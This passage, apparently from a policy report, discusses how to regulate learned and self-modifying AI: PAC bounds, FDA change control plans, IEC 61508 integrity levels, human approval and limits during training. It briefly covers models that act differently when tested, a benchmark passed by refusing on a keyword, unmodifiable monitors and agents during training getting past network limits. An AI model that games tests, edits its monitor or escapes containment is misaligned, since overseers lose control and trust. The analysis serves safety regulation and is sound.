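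A self-modifying learner can also undermine a PAC guarantee by enlarging the set of rules it chooses from. By the PAC formula, limiting error to 1% takes about 990 clean drives when the learner chooses among 1,000 rules and about 1,680 when it chooses among a million. If the set can grow without limit, no fixed number of drives is enough. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem by Wang and colleagues that gives an exact condition for preserving such guarantees, based on the capacity of the models that self-modification can reach.

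### Medical devices, aircraft and the AI Act

Regulators have had to decide which changes to review before release. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved medical device generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, through which the FDA authorises specified changes in advance as part of the original application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

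A plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. For software that looks for tumours in scans, it might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a reserved set. A version that looks for a different disease would need a new submission. The manufacturer has to test every retrained version, but the FDA, which has already approved the test, doesn't review each result before release.

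The pass mark determines how much a device can decline over many updates. If each version may score up to one point below the version before it, the device could be ten points worse after ten updates, although every update passed. This gradual decline in medical software is known as *bio-creep*, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of it by Feng, Emerson and Simon. Comparing every version with the original, or fixing the pass mark at one point below the original score, would limit the loss to one point.

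The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed during use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can retrain learned AI on the ground, but the new version needs safety assurance before it flies. For learning AI, evidence gathered before release can't be sufficient because the system changes afterward, so it would need continuing assurance in operation.

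The European Union's AI Act takes a position closer to the FDA's. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, a provider will have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A new assessment will be required after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

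The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a screening system that learns from the performance of the people it recommended gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done. If it wrongly rejects a whole group, new data won't correct the mistake, and a test based on the same records won't reveal it.

### Which changes to allow

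Testing every change is impractical if the system learns continuously. The car's Kalman filter adjusts its estimate of the brakes after each measurement, and nobody can complete 300 clean drives between measurements. It works much better to approve a range of changes in advance. Suppose engineers have proved that the car is safe on roads where the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s², as long as it plans for 3. They can let learning reduce the planned figure but never raise it above 3. At 20 m/s, a slippery road might lead the car to plan for 2 m/s² and leave 100 metres instead of 67. Every permitted figure leaves at least as much room as planning for 3, so the original proof covers them all. The drawback, as with any cautious assumption about the brakes, is that the car leaves extra distance on dry roads.

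Nobody can describe a safe range of parameters for a new version of a chatbot or a robotaxi's software. Developers can only specify acceptable test results, so approving changes in advance means testing each one against a pass mark fixed beforehand. This is still useful because it stops developers from adjusting the pass mark to suit a version they have already paid to train. But it has the usual weaknesses of testing, including that it can miss rare failures and that its results can mislead if a model detects that it is being tested.

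Requiring proof for every change suits narrow, precisely defined properties, such as the payment limit. It can also work for the learned part if that part is small enough for a verifier to analyse again after each update. Schmidhuber's demand for a proof of benefit is much harder to meet and less relevant to safety, since an update can make a car slightly slower without making it dangerous.

Freezing a system keeps the evidence for accepting it valid only while the system's surroundings stay the same. A frozen medical device can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners, and a frozen chatbot remains open to every attack that users have discovered. Leaving Waymo's software alone would have kept a known fault in how its cars responded to school buses, but some violations still occurred after the update that was supposed to fix it.

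Developers can reduce the risk of an update by keeping the old version ready to restore. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends this kind of rollback along with a trial release to a few users, tests that old abilities still work, and safety conditions that every version must meet. Rollback restores the software but can't undo a missed tumour or a collision. If one bad update could cause such harm, the learner needs limits that hold for every version, enforced by a monitor that it cannot edit. Changing the monitor then requires the same evidence as first approving it.

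## Should learning that cannot be verified be restricted?

If neither proofs nor tests can show that a learned system is safe enough, a regulator can choose among several restrictions, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for another. Under a *ban*, nobody may build or use the system. A *limit on use* permits it only for certain purposes or places, such as driving in cities where it doesn't snow. A *limit on autonomy* lets it act only within bounds that something else enforces, such as a verified emergency brake or a person who approves each decision. A *duty to monitor* lets it act freely, but its operator must look for failures and withdraw it if there are too many.

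### What standards and laws require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant before a tank bursts. Its part on software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), requires developers to specify what the safety software must do. The standard grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). A function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, the lowest level, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

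According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by one of the company's engineers, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level. Engineers may still use a technique that the standard doesn't recommend if they justify it to the assessor, so this isn't a ban. The standard's entry is also narrower than the blog post suggests, since it is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction".

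The cut-off roughly matches what tests can establish. By the rule of three, demonstrating SIL 1 requires 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred machines running continuously would complete in about four months. The same machines would need almost three and a half years for SIL 2 and about 340 years for SIL 4.

The standard also treats past use as evidence, but only as one measure among several. An older edition, IEC (2000), requires ten systems in different applications, an unchanged specification, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of service. If 100,000 hours is the total, a record with no failures supports an upper bound of three failures per 100,000 hours, which is too high even for SIL 1. The same edition notes that if the hardware never broke down, the record provides no evidence about the routines that detect breakdowns.

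The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints a newer technical report from IEC and its sister organisation ISO. It describes methods but imposes no requirements. It classifies AI components by whether they can affect a safety function and by whether engineers know how to make them safe enough:

| Can the component affect a safety function? | Existing methods are enough | Additional methods can fill the gaps | No known methods are enough | Can it learn during use? |
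|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, directly or indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards and additional requirements | No known way to reduce the risk sufficiently | No |
| No | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Yes |

Restricting learning that cannot be verified mainly limits autonomy. Engineers can still use a network that nobody knows how to verify, and even let it keep learning, as long as they separate it completely from whatever keeps people safe.

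Complete separation is hard to achieve because a car's network that cannot interfere with the emergency brake's software can still make the brake intervene more often by driving badly. The classification counts a component that changes how often a safety system must act as having an indirect effect on safety. Suppose a faulty sensor or worn part makes the brake fail once in 10,000 interventions. If the network triggers the brake once a year, the brake will fail about once in 10,000 years. If the network triggers it ten times a day, it will fail in less than three years on average. So even with a verified brake, engineers have to test how well the network drives.

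The ISO and IEC experts consider formal verification possible to some extent but "hardly possible for the whole AI system". They add that it is hard to specify every form a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical systems.

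Binding requirements may follow. The IEC 61508 entry on AI is under review, and the successor to the technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will have a part on requirements. Another part, with examples, was still a draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope includes using conventional safety functions to keep a system with AI safe.

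Aviation regulators also combine several kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models trained before use, not ones that learn in flight. The agency asks applicants for "learning assurance", which is documented evidence about the data, the training process and how well the model performs on new inputs. Applicants can use formal methods to provide part of this evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE, whose standards aircraft makers follow, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a development standard for machine learning.

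The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their use. Providers will have to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, document the results, make human oversight possible and monitor the systems after sale. The Act does not require a proof or set a required level of accuracy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for encouraging benchmarks without describing any that would show a system to be safe. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, because of their purpose rather than because they cannot be verified.

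In Britain, a developer may have to demonstrate that a system is safe, usually by following recognised standards. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, explains that AI methods differ too much from those standards for this to work, so developers need "alternative safety arguments", in effect a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires a safety case, although the preface to its 2019 draft warned that conforming to the standard doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

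### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer can learn from a mistake only if people survive it and can repair the damage. IET recommends precaution when there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. How much precaution is worthwhile depends on what a delay would achieve.

Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from releasing it is 10 units. If a year of research would reveal whether the disaster would happen, waiting would avoid that expected harm but lose 1 unit of benefits. If nobody learns anything in that year, the developer has lost a year's benefits and faces the same choice again. Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason for a temporary ban when research is likely to produce better evidence or safeguards. A permanent ban is justified only if the danger also outweighs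 all the future benefits.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If software would find tumours that doctors miss, some patients will die while regulators wait for evidence. Caution may still be justified, because one mistake by a widely used system could harm far more people than a year's delay. But regulators have to compare the two harms rather than assume that refusing approval is safe.

Another argument for restriction is that tests can't show that a catastrophe is rare enough. This is true when the required failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours, but proof doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a proof about the world also depends on assumptions that may be false. It is often easier to reduce the worst harm a system could do than to show that such harm is rare enough.

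Suppose a company is willing to lose an average of £1 a day to its agent's mistakes. If a verified limit caps each day's losses at £100, the company can accept one bad day in 100, and 300 clean days of testing would support that rate. If the agent could lose £10 million in a day, the company could accept only one bad day in 10 million, which would require 30 million clean days. Reducing the worst loss by a factor of 100,000 reduces the necessary testing by the same factor.

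The difficulty of testing for rare catastrophes is therefore mostly a reason to limit a system's use and autonomy. It is a reason to ban the system only when any limit strict enough to make the worst harm tolerable would stop the system being useful. Weapons are a plausible example, because a weapon that can't kill people has little military use. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes the defence analyst Mary Cummings's argument that generative AI should not be allowed to influence the control of any weapon, because it is too often wrong and may respond differently to the same input.

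Inconsistency is the weaker of these two reasons, because engineers can make a model choose its outputs without randomness, and a consistent controller can still be unsafe if, for example, it always brakes late. Cummings also objects that drones went through 30 years of military research and development while generative AI went through none. This supports keeping generative AI out of weapons until researchers have done that work. Only the claim that generative AI can never reason well enough under uncertainty would support a permanent ban.

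A duty to monitor does little against this kind of harm, because the first failure that monitoring detects may be the catastrophe itself.

### Who has to provide the evidence?

Developers know most about how they built a system and profit from selling it, while much of the risk falls on other people. This is a strong reason to make developers show that a system is acceptable, rather than make the public show that it is dangerous. If the burden were on the public, a lack of evidence would favour developers, and they would have less reason to look for failures.

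The history of medicine provides some support for this view. Stanovsky and colleagues recall thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Afterwards, the FDA required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it.

But "prove" in that rule doesn't mean mathematical proof. The FDA wanted more rigorous clinical trials, which are empirical validation. The rule settled who had to provide the evidence, but regulators still had to decide how strong it should be. Someone who wants developers to bear the burden of proof can therefore accept tests, a safety case or a theorem without contradicting themselves.

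A regulator can set a precise target, such as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours in a stated use, instead of requiring proof that no danger exists, which critics might say nobody can provide. A developer who can't meet that target could still apply for a narrower use in which failures would do less harm. Someone other than the developer should also judge the evidence, since a company that wants approval may report only its best test.

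### Crash tests, drugs and surgeons

Opponents of strict requirements point out that society accepts many things without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers explained its effects, and patients let surgeons operate even though no one has a theory of how the surgeon's brain works.

Stanovsky and colleagues reply that successful regulation relies on a causal theory that connects test results to future cases. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics gives good reason to expect that it will also protect them at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller. Drug trials use theories about which patient traits matter, such as weight. They argue that deep learning has no such theory, so nobody can choose test cases that represent future ones.

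Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in a test happens to contain the word "help", a model could pass by refusing only requests with that word. It might then comply with the request "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that no benchmark of any size can currently show how a model will behave in future.

This conclusion is too strong. A random sample of future requests would contain many dangerous ones without the word "help", so the toy model would fail the test. As long as the sample represents actual use, the rule of three bounds the failure rate without any theory of why the model succeeds. Regulators can learn a lot this way, as Waymo's record shows.

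But Stanovsky and colleagues are right about cases outside the sample. Physics gives engineers some idea of how a crash at 60 km/h will differ from one at 50, and pharmacologists know to be careful with patients whose kidneys work poorly. Nobody has a comparable theory of which changes to a question will make a language model fail. This supports approving a model for situations like those in its tests, but not for open-ended ones.

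They also object that developers who keep modifying a model until it passes may fit the benchmark by chance. This danger is real, but repeated attempts at a Seldonian test carry it too, and fresh test data with a stricter pass mark can control it.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) defend the comparison with surgeons in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that tests miss, but they consider it a fallacy to make an explanation of the model's internal workings the decisive condition for using it. Surgeons must pass exams and train under supervision. They are also monitored, can be held liable and can lose their licence, but nobody asks them to explain the neural processes behind each decision.

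Konrad and colleagues criticise demands for explanation, not demands for formal proof. Either demand can be met without the other. For example, a proof that a controller always brakes within the stopping distance needn't explain how its network works. Konrad and colleagues also use "verification" more broadly than this report, to include tests, expert review and legal appeals. Still, much of their argument applies to a requirement that every learned model have a mathematical proof.

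They would approve a particular use rather than a model, and only if it meets six conditions:

- The approval covers a defined use.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- The operator monitors performance after release.
- A named person or organisation is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can challenge it.
- Rules set in advance determine when to withdraw approval.

Missing one condition blocks approval, however well a system meets the others. They argue for approving uses separately because a model's ability can vary greatly between similar tasks, and because a use may lack safeguards even if the model performs well. If nobody can check a system's outputs in some field, it may still advise a person who is responsible for the decision, but it may not make important decisions alone.

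This rule could be very strict. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a study planned in advance to track performance after release. Konrad and colleagues say such a gap would block approval. The rule is also lenient, because it requires only that each condition be present and sufficiently documented. A developer could meet the condition on checking with tests that miss most failures, unless the regulator also sets a standard for the tests.

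The comparison with surgeons has limits too. A surgeon who develops a bad habit might operate on 300 patients before a hospital notices. Software with the same fault could process 3 million scans in that time, and every copy would make the same mistake. People know from long experience what a surgeon who passes the exams can do, but an AI system that passes them may fail at a task that looks almost identical to one on the exam. Licensing works best for AI when developers release a system gradually, someone notices failures quickly, and no single failure is catastrophic.

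Stanovsky and colleagues add that punishment can't reform an AI system. But regulators can fine the developer or withdraw the system, and either gives the developer a reason to be careful. The objection is more convincing when the harm would exceed what the developer could pay for.

### Does human approval solve the problem?

Stanovsky and colleagues propose two levels of regulation. For high-risk uses, such as medical devices and border control, a person would have to oversee and take responsibility for everything a deep-learning system recommends, however well it performs in tests. For low-risk uses, such as games and spam filters, the system would need only a label warning of possible failures.

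Requiring a person to approve each decision limits a system's autonomy. This is sensible for slow decisions that the person can check without relying on the system, but many high-risk decisions don't meet those conditions. A car at 20 m/s travels 30 metres in the 1.5 seconds a person might need to react, so nobody can approve each braking decision in time.

Human supervisors can also become overloaded. Carchidi describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals failed and some Waymo cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. Waymo's remote operators were apparently overwhelmed because so many cars needed help at once, and the company suspended its service for the day. A few people can supervise many machines if the machines fail at different times, but identical cars running the same software may all need help at the same time.

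Even with enough time, people may accept bad advice. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who didn't. If human judgement reliably filtered out errors, those using AI should have done no worse. Konrad and colleagues also cite research showing that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who judge them.

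The results therefore depend heavily on how people and software work together. Suppose software misses 5% of tumours, a doctor misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent. If both examine every scan and follow up anything that either finds, they miss only 0.5%. If the doctor can only approve or reject what the software finds, and wrongly rejects 10% of the real tumours among them, they miss 14.5%. A law that only requires human approval could permit either arrangement, even though the second is worse than using the software alone.

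Evidence from inside a model might help people decide where to look. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect information about hazards in a model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it. They take this as evidence that understanding a model doesn't ensure control over it. The result also suggests that a monitor could read those signals and alert a doctor when the model's answer ignores a hazard, though someone would have to test how often the monitor was wrong.

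### The costs of restriction

Restrictions can prevent benefits as well as harm. Based on the crash rates Waymo publishes, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its driverless cars over the same miles. If regulators had required a proof about the cars' neural networks, people would probably have driven those miles instead.

But nobody knew this result when the first cars went on the road. Regulators had to act on weaker evidence, and a less careful company might have produced much worse results. Limiting use is a good response because a small fleet can produce evidence at a tolerable risk. Over 5 million miles, we would expect about 19 injury crashes at the human rate and about 3 at Waymo's, so a small fleet could reveal a difference this large without driving hundreds of millions of miles. Regulators would need other evidence about disasters too rare to appear in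 such a trial.

A system that nobody outside the company can check may also bring little benefit. Konrad and colleagues cite a study of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. On records from one Florida county, COMPAS predicted no better than a formula with two inputs. Requiring the simpler tool would not have reduced accuracy there, and anyone could have checked the formula for every combination of inputs. This comparison does not show that either tool is fair or accurate enough for sentencing.

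Carchidi argues that unreliability limits the benefits of technology in general, since companies can't safely use general-purpose models where failures would hurt people. Carchidi therefore wants the United States to spend $1.5 billion over five years on research into systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules. If the research succeeds, strict requirements will become easier to meet, but adding rules may reduce the flexibility that makes the models useful.

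Restrictions can also move customers to less careful developers. Suppose a careful company causes one serious accident per million tasks, and a careless one causes five. A rule that applies only to the careful company makes it turn away some customers. For every million tasks it loses, the careful company causes one fewer accident, but if a fraction f of those tasks goes to the careless company, that company causes 5f more. The rule increases total accidents if f is above one fifth.

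This is a serious objection to voluntary restraint and to rules that apply in only one country, but it is much weaker against rules about use. If a hospital may buy only diagnostic software that meets a given standard, it can't avoid the rule by switching to a careless supplier. Konrad and colleagues argue similarly that regulators can't easily control every copy of a model that anyone can download, but they can hold the bank or hospital that uses one responsible. Rules about use won't stop a criminal who downloads a model to commit fraud, or help if the main danger is that someone builds the model at all. For those dangers, regulators would need controls on development or distribution that also cover other countries.

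### Proofs of the wrong property

A law that requires a proof gives developers an incentive to prove whatever is easiest, such as that a car controller's program never crashes.

In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) calls the choice of which properties to verify the fundamental question. He directs research programmes at a French institute that develops verification tools, so he has an interest in their use, but he also describes their limits. If a learned controller has a mathematical specification, as ACAS Xu does, engineers can try to prove that the controller meets it. Without a specification, they can still analyse the controller's robustness.

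A general requirement for proof could therefore produce many proofs of robustness, because that is the property the tools can verify. A system that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust. A camera system that never recognises people in wheelchairs might also pass easily, because small changes in lighting would not change its wrong answer.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing, as when a coding benchmark accepts incomplete solutions, so this objection doesn't favour tests over proofs. It does support having someone other than the developer choose the property to be proved, and trying the system in realistic situations even after a proof. An independent group could examine the specification separately from the proof and ask what a harmful system could do without violating it.

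Requiring proof can be reasonable if the property to be proved is the right one. Terrier reports that engineers used formal methods on a learned system for detecting broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. They proved where it met its specification and that it tolerated realistic disturbances in its inputs. Certification processes for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants already recommend formal methods for conventional software, although De Millo and colleagues dismissed program proofs in 1979.

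It can also be easier to enforce a property than to prove that a model has it. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that checking whether a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, which makes it intractable in the worst case. But a developer could add a short program that capitalises the first letter of every sentence, and verify that program instead. A regulator who required a proof about the model, rather than about the complete system, would ban the model unnecessarily. The same approach works for a spending limit, but no short program can correct harmful medical advice.

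### Restrictions during training

Most of these rules apply when somebody sells or uses a system. That may be too late if the system can act on the outside world while it is still learning. During training, an agent might run programs, search for weaknesses in a network or contact other computers.

A regulator could require a safety case before such training begins. Developers can't test the final model before it exists, and tests of an earlier version may miss abilities that emerge later, so the safety case would have to rely mainly on limits around the learner. It could include a proof that a small gateway program forwards only approved network requests, evidence that the learner has no other connection, and trials in which experts try to get past the limits.

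Some of this evidence can go out of date during training. A barrier that stops today's agent may not stop a much more capable version next month, especially if the original trials relied on human attackers who overlooked a weakness. The developer could decide in advance when training must stop for new tests and which results would prevent it from resuming. More frequent tests leave less time for an unexpected ability to develop between them, but each one delays training and costs money.

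Applying the same restriction to every learning system would make little sense. A network that labels photographs cannot contact another computer, however long it trains, so a mistake during training does no harm until someone uses the result. An agent with access to real computers can do harm from its first action, so a requirement that applies only to the finished agent would leave its training unregulated.
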